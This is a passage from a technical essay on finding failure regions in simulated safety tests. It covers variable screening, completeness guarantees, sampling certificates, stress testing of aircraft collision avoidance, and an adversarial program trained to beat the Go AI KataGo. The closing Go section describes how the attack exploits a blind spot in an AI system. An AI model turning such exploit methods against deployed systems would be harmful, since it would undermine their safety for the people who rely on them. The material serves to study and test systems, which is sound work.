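With *k* variables, *k* + 1 runs give one elementary effect for each. The tester repeats this from other starting points, typically 4 to 10, and averages the absolute effects. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) explains how to sort variables into three groups using this average and the standard deviation of the effects. A variable with a low average has a negligible effect. One with a high average and a low standard deviation has about the same effect everywhere. If both are high, the effect depends on the variable's own value or on the other variables.

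*Sobol indices* divide up the variance of the score. A variable's first-order index is the share of the variance that it accounts for alone. Its total index also includes its interactions:

total index = (average variance left when all the other variables are held fixed) / (variance of the score).

Estimating the indices takes *N*(*k* + 2) runs, where *N* is often 1,000 or more. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) adds that the variables must be independent and the output a single number.

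Testers often use Morris screening to decide which variables deserve a Sobol analysis. Sohier, Farges and Piet-Lahanier (2014), in *Improvement of the Representativity of the Morris Method for Air-Launch-to-Orbit Separation*, studied a simulation of a space launcher separating from its carrier aircraft. The simulation had 49 variables, and the score was the smallest distance between the two vehicles. A Sobol analysis would have needed at least 50,000 runs of 15 seconds each, or almost nine days. Morris screening from eight starting points takes 400 runs, or 100 minutes. They warn that Morris screening can underestimate the influence of an important variable, and that fixing such a variable leads to wrong conclusions in the later analysis.

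### A lane change in which the gap seemed not to matter

Khatun, Litagin and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-based Parameter Boundary Reduction Approach for Highly Automated Driving Vehicles*, calculated Sobol indices for a simulated car that changes lanes in front of a faster or slower vehicle. They varied four variables and used time-to-collision as the score. Their largest analysis used 60,000 runs, from which they calculated each index with four formulas. In a separate step, they changed the variables in order of importance and noted which values were safe, judging safety by whether the vehicles collided.

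| Variable | Range tested | Total index, Jansen's formula | Total index, Saltelli's formula | Range listed as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 100–160 km/h | 0.86 | 0.95 | 100–160 km/h |
| Speed of the vehicle behind | 120–160 km/h | 0.83 | 0.91 | 120–145 km/h |
| Gap between them | 0–80 m | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 64–80 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 1–3 s | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 1–3 s |

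Khatun and colleagues used the indices only to rank the variables, not to drop any. But testers commonly drop variables with an index below 0.01, and that rule would remove the gap if the indices came from Jansen's formula, which Khatun and colleagues recommend for large samples. If a tester then fixed the gap at the study's initial value of 65 metres, which is in the safe fifth of the range, the search could not find any collision that happens only at shorter gaps. The table lists no unsafe values for the car's own speed, which has the highest index.

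The gap and the duration have almost identical indices under all four formulas. This would happen if neither variable had much effect on the score and the formulas returned the same estimation error for both. So the gap probably had little effect on the recorded time-to-collision, although it did affect whether collisions occurred. The safe ranges are provisional because Khatun and colleagues still planned to verify them, but the contrast shows how a variable can affect failure while having little effect on the score.

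### A pocket that screening removes

The same thing can happen even when the indices are estimated perfectly. Take four independent variables, *X*₁ to *X*₄, each uniform between 0 and 1. *X*₁ might be the distance to a pedestrian, and the others the street lighting, the brightness of the pedestrian's clothes and the cleanness of the camera. A negative score is a failure. The score is *X*₁ except in a small pocket where *X*₂ and *X*₃ are below 0.05 and *X*₄ is below 0.04. In that pocket, the street and clothes are dark and the camera is dirty, so the score is *X*₁ − 1 and the car fails at any distance.

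The pocket's volume is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.0001. The variance of the score has two parts:

- *X*₁ contributes 1/12, or 0.0833.
- The drop of 1 inside the pocket contributes 0.0001 × 0.9999, or about 0.0001.

The total is 0.0834. *X*₂ affects the score only if *X*₃ and *X*₄ are both low enough, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. In that case, the score drops by 1 with a probability of 0.05, so its variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. On average, the variance due to *X*₂ is 0.002 × 0.0475 = 0.000095, and its total index is

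0.000095 / 0.0834 ≈ 0.001.

This is about a ninth of the 0.01 cut-off. *X*₃ and *X*₄ have practically the same index, so the tester keeps only *X*₁. With the other three variables fixed at 0.5, the score never drops below zero, so even a search that maps the remaining space perfectly will find no failure.

In practice, the tester has to estimate the index. With *N* = 1,000, which means 6,000 runs, there is an 83% chance that no pair of runs differing only in *X*₂ has one run inside the pocket and the other outside, in which case Jansen's formula gives exactly zero. One such pair gives 0.006, which is still below the cut-off. But the chance that at least one of the 6,000 runs fails is almost 40%, so a tester should check the screening runs for failures before averaging the results.

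Morris screening may have no chance of detecting an effect of *X*₂. Sohier and colleagues use four, six or eight evenly spaced levels for each variable, and the lowest of these is at least 0.0625, so none of their runs could fall in the pocket. Morris's original levels include the endpoints 0 and 1. With four of those levels and ten starting points, the chance of seeing an effect of *X*₂ is 27%, but only because this pocket lies in a corner. If it lay between 0.50 and 0.55, the original levels would miss it too.

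### Measuring the effect on failure

One remedy is to replace the score with a *failure indicator*, which is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it passes. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) calls this target sensitivity analysis, because it measures how the variables influence whether a failure occurs. In the example, the indicator's variance is about 0.0001 and the part due to *X*₂ is still 0.000095, so the total index of *X*₂ is 0.95.

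| Variable | Total index for the score | Total index for failure | First-order index for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| *X*₂ | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| *X*₃ | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| *X*₄ | 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.002 |

For a rare failure, the total index is roughly the probability that a failing run would pass if the tester redrew only that variable. A tester who has one failing run can estimate this for every variable in 80 runs by redrawing each one 20 times. Redrawing *X*₂ should give about 19 passes. Without a failing run, the indicator is zero in every run, so its variance is zero and the index is zero divided by zero. The tester needs about 30,000 uniform runs for a 95% chance of hitting this pocket, and a tester who hits it has already found the failures that screening might have hidden.

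*Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) presents a method that calculates failure indices from existing failures with almost no extra computation. With many variables, though, it works well only for first-order and other low-order indices. Low street lighting alone almost never causes a failure, so the first-order index of *X*₂ is about 0.002, and the usual cut-off would drop *X*₂ again.

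Known failures can also make these measures miss a pocket. Suppose the car also fails whenever *X*₁ is below 0.1. This large region raises the indicator's variance to about 0.09, and the total index of *X*₂ falls from 0.95 to 0.001. A tester who screens on failures pooled from the whole space would then drop *X*₂ even after hitting the pocket. Calculating the indices separately for each known failure region avoids this.

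Other failure-oriented measures also need failures in the sample. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) describes one by Lemaître, which measures how much the failure probability changes when the tester alters a variable's distribution. If the sample contains no failures, the estimated probability is zero both before and after the change.

Demirhan and colleagues looked for screening methods designed for pass-or-fail results and found only one earlier work, a 2011 thesis. They adapted an existing method and tested it with 100 artificial variables, ten of which mattered. It worked well with the right thresholds, but setting one too high made it miss most of the important variables. Its underlying model adds up a separate effect for each variable, so it has no term for a failure that requires three conditions at once. They advise testers to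 worry more about dropping an important variable than about keeping a useless one.

### Screening again near known failures

A tester can also repeat the screening wherever the search finds a failure. Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2021) combine search and screening in *Scenario Optimisation and Sensitivity Analysis for Safe Automated Driving Using Gaussian Processes*. Their search moves towards the performance boundary in steps, and they calculate Sobol indices from its surrogate model instead of running more simulations.

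In the example, one failing run and four more runs are enough for this check. From a point in the pocket, raising *X*₂ by 0.5 increases the score by 1, while raising *X*₁ by the same amount increases it by only 0.5, so *X*₂ now looks twice as influential. In the launcher simulation, the same check would take 49 runs for each failure.

The check must include the variables that the tester dropped earlier, or it can't correct the mistake. It also has to start from a failure, and the search will never find one in this pocket if the tester has fixed *X*₂ at 0.5.

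### Varying the dropped variables at random

A tester can draw new values for the dropped variables in every run, instead of fixing them, while the search controls the others. In the example, each run then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing in the pocket, whatever value of *X*₁ the search chooses. Even if the search keeps choosing the same value of *X*₁, 30,000 runs have a 95% chance of hitting the pocket at least once, because each run is an independent draw of the three variables that matter. If the tester drops only *X*₂, the chance again depends on where the search places *X*₃ and *X*₄.

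In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues compared random and fixed values in tests of a simulated cruise control. They made 50 faulty versions of the software and counted how many each set of scenarios exposed. Experts had divided the range of each continuous variable into three parts and chosen a value for each part. Eighty scenarios with random values from those parts exposed significantly more faulty versions than 80 with the experts' values. Thirty scenarios with values drawn from the whole ranges did about as well as the 80 with fixed values. The study did not screen out any variables, and its fixed variables still had three values each, so a search that allows only one value would probably do worse.

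Varying the dropped variables at random needs no extra runs, but it makes the score noisy, because two runs with the same settings for the remaining variables can give different results. A surrogate model with a noise term may treat a single failure as an outlier, so the tester should record every failure separately, along with the values drawn. The noise is small if the screening was right. In the example, the three dropped variables together account for 0.12% of the score's variance. A low sensitivity index is therefore a weak reason to fix a variable rather than vary it. A better reason is that the variable is hard to change, as the road map is.

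### When dropping a variable is sound

Fixing a variable is harmless if it can't affect the outcome, for example because neither the software nor the simulated physics uses it. The tester can check this by reading the code. If the goal is to estimate the failure probability, it is also reasonable to fix variables that hardly affect that probability. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) recommends fixing those whose total index for failure is close to zero.

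For region recall, "close to zero" isn't enough. If *p* is the failure probability and the tester fixes the variable at a random value, the average volume of failing scenarios that the search will wrongly see as safe is

total index for failure × *p* × (1 − *p*).

With an index of 0.01 and a failure probability of 10%, this is 0.0009, almost the volume of the haze pocket. A tester who cares about pockets of that size needs a stricter cut-off and enough runs to estimate such a small index.

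A more direct check is to run *N* uniform scenarios with all variables free, then rerun each failure with the dropped variables fixed. If every failure persists, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fixing those variables hides failures in less than 3/*N* of the space. With 3,000 runs, the limit is 0.1%. Ruling out a hidden pocket as small as the one in the example takes 30,000 runs, the same number needed to find it by uniform sampling.

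Screening can take fewer runs than this only if the tester assumes something about the system. *Identifying the important factors in simulation models with many factors* describes a binary-search method that approximates the simulation by a simple polynomial with few interactions. If the approximation is good, a few runs can show that a variable doesn't matter anywhere. But a simple polynomial, like a smooth surrogate model, is a poor fit for software that switches to another detection method when several conditions coincide.

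## Guarantees of completeness and the assumptions they need

Like screening, any method that claims to have found every failure region depends on an assumption about the system, because its runs always leave gaps where another region could lie. Researchers have closed these gaps by assuming that the score changes no faster than some limit, that it follows a statistical model, or that danger always grows in a particular direction. Certificates based on random sampling assume almost nothing about the system, but they put an upper bound on the probability of failure, not on the number of failure regions.

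### A limit on how fast the score changes

As before, every variable is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a negative score means failure. Suppose the score can't change by more than *L* per unit of distance in the scenario space, where *L* is called a *Lipschitz constant*. Then a run that passes with a margin of *m* proves that every scenario within a distance of *m*/*L* passes too.

A tester can use this to clear the whole space with a grid. With *d* variables and cells of side *s*, the corners of a cell lie *s*√*d*/2 from its centre. If the tester runs the scenario at the centre of every cell and all runs pass with a margin of at least *m*, the space contains no failure as long as

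*s* ≤ 2*m* / (*L*√*d*).

For *L* = 2 and *m* = 0.2, the numbers are:

| Variables | Largest spacing | Runs | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.115 | 9³ = 729 | 12 hours |
| 6 | 0.082 | 13⁶ ≈ 4.8 million | 9 years |
| 10 | 0.063 | 16¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion | 2 million years |

If the assumption is true, this conclusion is certain and covers failure pockets of every size, which uniform sampling can never achieve. It holds however the tester chose the runs, including by adaptive search. Adaptive search can also reduce the number of runs needed, because it can space them widely where the system is very safe. With *L* = 2 and three variables, a run that passes with a margin of 0.8 rules out failure in 64 times the volume that a run with a margin of 0.2 does.

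The margins shrink to zero near a known failure region, and so do the cleared areas. If a system has known failures, a tester can therefore prove at best that all failures lie in the known regions or in a thin strip around them.

The haze pocket in the pedestrian example shows how the assumption can be wrong. Suppose the score is 0.2 at the edge of the pocket and −0.2 at its centre. The centre is 0.05 from the nearest edge, so *L* must be at least 8. Assuming *L* = 2 rules out this pocket, so a tester's certificate based on that value wouldn't apply to the real space. With *L* = 8 the grid needs 42,875 runs, whereas about 3,000 uniform runs give a 95% chance of hitting the pocket.

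*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) proves a general version of this trade-off for errors in simulation models. Confining an error of a given size to a region half as wide requires twice the *L*. If the score jumps at the region's edge, no finite *L* is large enough, so no grid can show that the space is free of failures.

Testers can't determine *L* from their results, because the steepest slope between any two runs is only a lower bound on *L*. In the underwater-vehicle example with the tide, all 13 runs scored 50 metres, so the steepest observed slope was zero.

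### Sorting every scenario with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process replaces the strict limit on slopes with an assumption about which scores are probable. Gotovos and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, use one to sort a finite list of candidate scenarios by whether they score above or below a threshold. After each run, the model gives every unsorted candidate an interval of plausible scores. A candidate counts as safe once its whole interval lies above the threshold, and as a failure once it lies below, with a small tolerance in both cases. The search keeps running the unsorted candidate whose side of the threshold is most in doubt until it has sorted the whole list.

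Gotovos and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the search classifies every candidate correctly, except perhaps some whose scores lie within the tolerance of the threshold. This guarantee is useful to a tester looking for missed regions because it covers all the candidates at once. If the candidates form a fine grid, the search will, with the same probability, find every failure region that contains at least one grid point scoring below the threshold by more than the tolerance. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many runs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

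The intervals are wide, to allow for the many candidates and repeated checks. After *t* runs with |*D*| candidates, each extends √β standard deviations to either side of the prediction, where

β = 2 ln(|*D*|π²*t*² / 6δ).

In the tide example, with one candidate per minute from midnight to noon and δ set to 5%, the intervals after the 13 hourly runs extend 5.5 standard deviations, whereas the stopping rule from structural reliability required only 2. But under the smooth model with a length scale of two hours, the predicted score at 2:30 was 28 standard deviations above zero. The search would therefore classify every start time as safe and stop, although missions that start between 2:20 and 2:40 fail.

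The jagged model, by contrast, put the prediction only 2.5 standard deviations above zero, which satisfied the older rule but isn't enough here. The search would go on to test the half hours and find the failure at 2:30. So the wider intervals help only if the *kernel*, the formula for how similar the scores of nearby scenarios are, allows sudden changes.

The theorem doesn't apply to the smooth case, so that case doesn't contradict it. The theorem assumes that the true score is a random draw from the Gaussian process with exactly the kernel that the search uses. The probability 1 − δ is therefore taken over hypothetical systems drawn from that process, which practically never have a 20-minute pocket 350 metres deep. Gotovos and colleagues call estimating such regions from few samples without any assumptions "a hopeless endeavor", but they don't provide a way to check the kernel.

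Later research has mostly improved other parts of the method. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) deals with continuous spaces, because reducing them to a list of candidates can give poor results. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) presents a stopping rule meant to avoid unnecessary exploration. This saves runs, but a tester worried about isolated pockets of failure is concerned about exploring too little. *Active learning for distributionally robust level-set estimation* (2021) assumes a Gaussian process "for theoretical reasons".

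### When danger only grows in one direction

Some systems have an *orthogonally monotone* failure set, which means that any scenario at least as extreme in every variable as a failing scenario also fails. For example, a car that hits a pedestrian at 40 km/h will usually also do so at 50 km/h in the same conditions. This assumption allows sudden jumps from success to failure, so it requires no limit on how steeply the system's behavior changes.

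Under this assumption, one passing run shows that the system also passes in every milder scenario. Suppose the car in the pedestrian example stops in time at 50 km/h, with a visibility of 100 metres and the pedestrian 30 metres away. It must then also stop in time whenever the speed is lower, the visibility is better and the pedestrian is farther away. These scenarios make up 27% of the box.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses this to estimate the probability of rare crashes. Its method, Deep-PrAE, addresses a weakness of *importance sampling*, the weighted oversampling of dangerous scenarios that defensive mixtures also use. Arief and colleagues prove that if importance sampling misses a failure region, its estimate can be far too low while its reported error stays small.

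Suppose a system has one variable, which follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the system fails when that variable is above 4 or below −3.6. A tester who knows only about the upper region samples from a bell curve centred on 4. The estimated failure probability settles near 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about a sixth of the true value of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. After 10,000 runs, the reported standard error would be about 2%, even though the chance that any run reached the lower region is less than one in a billion.

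Deep-PrAE reverses the direction of the error in these steps:

1. Collect passing and failing runs with any search method, including an adaptive one.
2. Mark everything milder than a passing run as safe, and treat the whole rest of the space as failure. This is an *outer bound*, because it contains every true failure.
3. Train a neural network to separate passes from failures, then adjust its threshold until its safe side lies entirely within the area marked as safe. The network gives the outer bound a simpler shape.
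4. Find the most probable scenarios in each part of the outer bound, which Arief and colleagues call dominating points, and draw new samples around all of them to estimate the bound's probability.

Part of the space that the search never visited counts as failure, so poor exploration makes the estimate too high. A tester might therefore reject a safe system, but is unlikely to approve a dangerous one.

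In a two-variable example with a probability as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴, a basic importance-sampling search found only one of two dominating points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its reported error was usually below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds always contained the true value, even though it started from the basic search's samples. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, reports an upper bound up to 2.5 times the true probability for a ten-step random walk.

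They also simulated a car that follows another for 60 seconds. The car in front changes its throttle at random every four seconds, which gives 15 variables. In one setting, using the neural network reduced the number of dominating points in the outer bound from 5,644 to 42 and cut the estimate's relative error to a third. Arief and colleagues calculate that Deep-PrAE would need 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million, while ordinary random sampling would take 3.7 months.

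This speed depends on monotonicity, and the evidence for it is thin. Arief and colleagues inspected two-dimensional slices through 5 of the 15 variables, covering 10 of the 105 possible pairs, with the other variables held constant. The crashes looked monotone in every slice. They describe the driving example only as close to monotone, but the theorem requires exact monotonicity. They also acknowledge that the method gives no guarantee for other tasks.

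Driving risk is often not monotonic in timing. A pedestrian who starts to cross very early finishes before the car arrives, and one who starts very late crosses behind it, so only the times in between are dangerous. Reversing the direction of the timing variable doesn't make the risk monotonic. A tester could split the variable's range at the most dangerous moment, but that moment changes with the car's speed. Early braking by a car in front may also be dangerous by itself but make a later emergency stop safer, because both cars have already slowed down.

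A switch in the software also violates the assumption. In the pedestrian example, the car stops safely at 36 km/h with 79 metres of visibility and the pedestrian 19 metres away. This scenario is more extreme in every variable than any in the haze pocket, so after that single run Deep-PrAE would mark the whole pocket as safe, again underestimating the danger.

Monotonicity is a strong assumption for region recall because it implies that all failures form a single region. From any failure, a tester can make every variable more extreme until the scenario reaches the most dangerous corner of the space, and every scenario on the way also fails, so all failures are connected through that corner. Deep-PrAE protects against overlooking part of a failure region, but not against missing isolated pockets, because its assumption rules them out. The one-variable example above allows two regions only because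 Arief and colleagues apply monotonicity separately on each side of the origin.

### Limits on the probability of failure

If every run in a set drawn independently from the operational distribution passes, the 3/*v* rule gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, whatever the shape of the failure set. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* provides a similar bound for searches that concentrate on known failures.

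The method keeps adaptive search and certification apart. An adaptive search first learns roughly where the failures are. The tester then fixes a defensive mixture of the learned and operational distributions and draws *N* new, independent runs from it. With a confidence of 1 − β, the probability of failure is at most

average + √(2*V* ln(2/β) / *N*) + 7*W* ln(2/β) / (3(*N* − 1)).

The average covers all runs, counting each pass as zero and each failure as its weight. *V* is the variance of these values and *W* is the largest possible weight. The first search affects only where the new runs are likely to land, so lock-in during that search can loosen the limit but not make it false.

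A test with a simulated four-rotor drone shows this. The drone had to keep its height within limits, and its starting state had 12 variables. The learned failure set missed some failures, but only 15% of the runs came from the learned distribution. The other 85% came from the assumed operational distribution and were in effect a very large exploration reserve. With a million runs and 99.9999% confidence, the upper limit on the failure probability was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary random sampling. The true probability was about 1.37%.

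The advantage depends on knowing where some failures are. If none of the runs fail, the first two terms are zero, and the 95% confidence limit is about 10/*N* with the quadrotor's mixture, compared with 3/*N* for ordinary random sampling. A tester with 3,000 passing runs could claim a failure probability below 0.1% from ordinary sampling but only below 0.34% from this method.

Neither limit indicates how many failure regions exist, and neither does a discovery probability. The same certificate would be valid whether there were one region or a thousand small ones, each with its own fault.

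The limit also applies only to the stated distribution. If visibility between 80 and 100 metres is ten times as common in another city, the haze pocket's contribution could be ten times as large there. If no scenario is more than, say, ten times as probable in the new city as in the original distribution, the tester can still use the certificate there, with a limit ten times as large. If the new city has situations that the original distribution excluded, the certificate gives no limit.

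### The wall that the samples missed

Aguilar Martín's experiments show what can happen when a program passes a sampling check and is then used on a different distribution. The program simulates a physical system, and a planner uses it to choose actions. It passes the check if it reproduces a set of random runs of the real system.

One of the systems is a cart on a straight track. There is a small reward on the left and a larger one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the larger one. The faulty program is the true one without the rule for the wall. The planner that uses it drives the cart right, hits the wall and keeps trying to drive through it for the rest of the episode. With the correct program, the planner goes left and earns an average return of 17.77.

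The acceptance test can detect the missing rule only if one of its random runs touches the wall. If this happens in a share *r* of random runs, all *N* runs miss it with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*, the same formula as for missing a failure region. The results depend on the position of the wall:

| Position of the wall | Random runs that touch it | Chance that 40 runs miss it | Chance that 80 runs miss it | Average return with the faulty program |
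|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.00001 |
| 5 | 8% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.00006 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 40% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 82% | 0.94 |

With the wall at position 10, a sampling certificate could correctly bound the probability that a random run touches it at well under 1%. The planner still hit the wall in all 20 test episodes, because its mistaken program made that route look the most rewarding. The certificate covers only the random runs, and the planner's runs follow a different distribution.

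If the sample contains no contact with the wall, the faulty and the true program give identical answers on every sampled input. Aguilar Martín proves that no score based only on those answers can distinguish the two programs, so requiring a closer match doesn't help. In experiments with programs written by language models, every sample without a contact led to an accepted program that lacked the rule, both for the cart and for a similar pendulum. When the sample contained contacts, OpenAI's GPT-5.x models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. But when the obstacle was a disc or a square in a plane, none of 156 attempts produced the right rule, even with contacts in the sample.

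Aguilar Martín also calculates a Lipschitz certificate for the cart's acceptance test. With high probability, it rules out an error as large as the one at the wall wherever the program and the real system both have a Lipschitz constant *L* of at most 5.77. Only 1.9% of the situations that the planner queried the faulty program about were in the certified part of the space. The wall itself has no finite *L* because the cart's speed drops to zero instantly there.

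The formula for missing the wall can be extended to adaptive search. If *r*ᵢ is the chance that run *i* hits a region after all earlier runs have missed it, the probability that every run misses is exactly

(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*_N).

In an adaptive search these chances are usually unknown, but reserving some runs for random exploration guarantees a minimum. Under an ε-greedy rule with uniform random picks and ε = 0.1, every run has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the haze pocket, regardless of how the other picks are made. About 30,000 runs then give at least a 95% chance of finding it, without any assumption about the score.

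### Can a tester check the assumptions?

A single result can disprove some of these assumptions. If two runs lie 0.1 apart and their scores differ by 0.5, *L* is at least 5. A pass in a scenario more extreme than a known failure disproves monotonicity. A score 200 standard deviations from its prediction is strong evidence that the kernel is wrong.

Runs alone can't confirm these assumptions. For any finite set of results, a second system could give the same results and also have a small failure pocket between the runs. A tester who can observe only the system's outputs, as with a black box, can't tell the two apart. Cross-validation, which checks how well a model predicts runs left out of its training data, has the same limitation. In the tide example, a model trained on any 12 of the hourly runs predicts the thirteenth perfectly.

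A tester could instead check an assumption such as monotonicity on random pairs of scenarios. The tester draws one scenario uniformly and a second that is more extreme in every variable, and counts a violation if only the milder one fails. If 3,000 pairs show no violation, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of pairs violate the assumption. But the haze pocket causes a violation only if the milder scenario lands inside it, which happens in at most one pair in 1,000. This check therefore takes at least as many runs as looking for the pocket directly.

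The assumptions behind a sampling certificate are easier to defend, because the tester controls whether the runs are independent and can compare the assumed distribution with recorded traffic. The comparison is least reliable for rare conditions, because the recordings contain few examples of them.

Access to the software helps more than extra runs, because engineers can list the thresholds at which the software changes methods and test each side separately. In the pedestrian example, a Lipschitz bound might hold within each detection method even though the score jumps between them. This works for thresholds written into the code, but not for abrupt changes that a neural network may have learned.

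Testers can't confirm the assumptions from a black box, so they should state them, with the numbers, next to the certificate's conclusion. Suppose a tester has six variables, a budget of 729 runs and a margin of 0.2 in every run. With *L* = 2, a complete grid would need 4.8 million runs. But if the tester assumes *L* = 0.49, a grid with three values per variable is enough, and 729 passing runs prove that the space contains no failures. If the report gives only "no failures, by Lipschitz bound", readers can't tell that the tester chose *L* to fit the budget. Testers should therefore choose *L* before the search and give their reasons for it. An engineer who knows that the car switches detection methods in haze could then object before anyone relies on the result.

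## Aircraft collision avoidance and Go: which missed failures matter most

A tester who can't be sure of finding every failure region has to decide which kinds to look for first. For an airliner, it makes sense to start with the failures that ordinary traffic is most likely to produce. If an opponent is trying to make the system fail, whether the opponent can cause a failure matters much more than how likely it is to happen by accident.

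### Searching for the most likely near-collision

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a system that detects nearby traffic and tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off. ACAS X is the designated successor to the older system, TCAS. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X. The method looks for the most likely way an encounter can end in a near-collision, defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

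Each search starts from one encounter with fixed initial positions and speeds. The simulator advances one second at a time and draws the pilots' turns, climbs and accelerations from a statistical model of US radar data, which serves as the operational distribution. A full sequence of draws is a path, and its reward has two parts:

- Each step adds the logarithm of the draw's probability density.
- At the end, a near-collision earns a fixed bonus. Any other path loses points equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.

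Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most likely path that ends in failure gets the highest total. One near-collision in the study had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which contributes about −40 points. A path ten times as likely would score 2.3 points more.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator is too complicated for the search to set the manoeuvres directly, so the search chooses seeds for the simulator's random number generators instead. The same seeds always reproduce the same path. A tree search extends the most promising sequences of seeds, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

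In 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found 18 that could end in a near-collision. Random sampling with the same computing time found none. Lee and colleagues chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In 100 three-aircraft encounters, the search found 25 near-collisions. Some of these exposed a flaw in how the aircraft coordinate. The aircraft exchange messages in pairs, so all three can receive contradictory messages and be instructed to fly at the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

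Lee and colleagues also searched 2,700 encounters for paths on which ACAS X fails but TCAS does not. They kept the ten best paths from each encounter. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near-collision, and these came from 10 encounters. The reverse search found 39 paths, from 22 encounters, on which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. The difference agrees with conventional simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%.

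### What a likelihood reward ignores

Once the search has found a failure, it only tries to make that failure more likely, so lock-in is part of the design. In the first two experiments, the search returned only the best path for each encounter, so the results would omit a second, slightly less likely way to collide.

The most likely failing path may also lie outside the most likely failure region. Suppose a system has one variable and two failure regions. The first has a probability density of 2 and a width of 0.001, so its probability is 0.002. The second has a density of 0.5 and a width of 0.1, so its probability is 0.05. A search for the most likely failure would lead to the first region, although the second accounts for 25 times as many failures.

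The search rarely tries very unlikely manoeuvres, because random seeds produce manoeuvres at their ordinary frequencies. A two-aircraft search ran 2,000 paths of at most 50 steps, or up to 100,000 draws, so a manoeuvre with a one-in-a-million chance per draw had less than a 10% chance of appearing even once. The model also excluded sensor noise, pilots who disobeyed an instruction, and any variation in how long pilots took to respond.

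Searches found no near-collision in 82 of the two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues say it remained uncertain in such cases whether a near-collision was unreachable or the search had missed one.

They also set aside some failures that the search did find. In one kind, two aircraft are about to pass at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerates vertically towards the other, leaving the system no time to react. Earlier warnings would help but would also produce more unnecessary alerts, and pilots almost never fly this way. Accepting these failures is a sensible trade-off in civil traffic, but a hostile pilot could perform the manoeuvre on purpose.

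Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, applied the approach to a version of ACAS X for small drones. Their search learned a rule for choosing disturbances that caused a near-collision in 97% of runs. To preserve variety, they mixed disturbances chosen around that rule with ordinary random ones, much like a defensive mixture. In a simple runway example, this gave a failure probability of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, compared with a true value of 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. That is accurate for such a rare event, but, as with subset simulation, the probability estimate can be good even when the search has missed a failure region.

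### A Go strategy that ordinary play almost never produces

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The second program could query KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see the network's weights.

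An attacker that starts out playing at random loses almost every game, so it gets little guidance on how to improve. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained theirs against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved. Testers could use the same approach when nearby test results don't guide the search toward a failure pocket, since the pocket may be larger in a weakened version of the system.

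The first attack made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against such passes, it lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the repaired program and found a different weakness. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

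This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for KataGo to play much better than the best humans. At 10 million positions, which takes over an hour per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attack took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Even amateurs beat the attacker.

One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

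Self-play had apparently missed the weakness because such rings are rare. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* suggested that the network learned a simple rule for judging whether a group is safe. The rule works in more than 99.9% of cases, so ordinary games gave training little reason to replace it. The commenter was only about 70% confident in this explanation.

### Defences that beat every known attack

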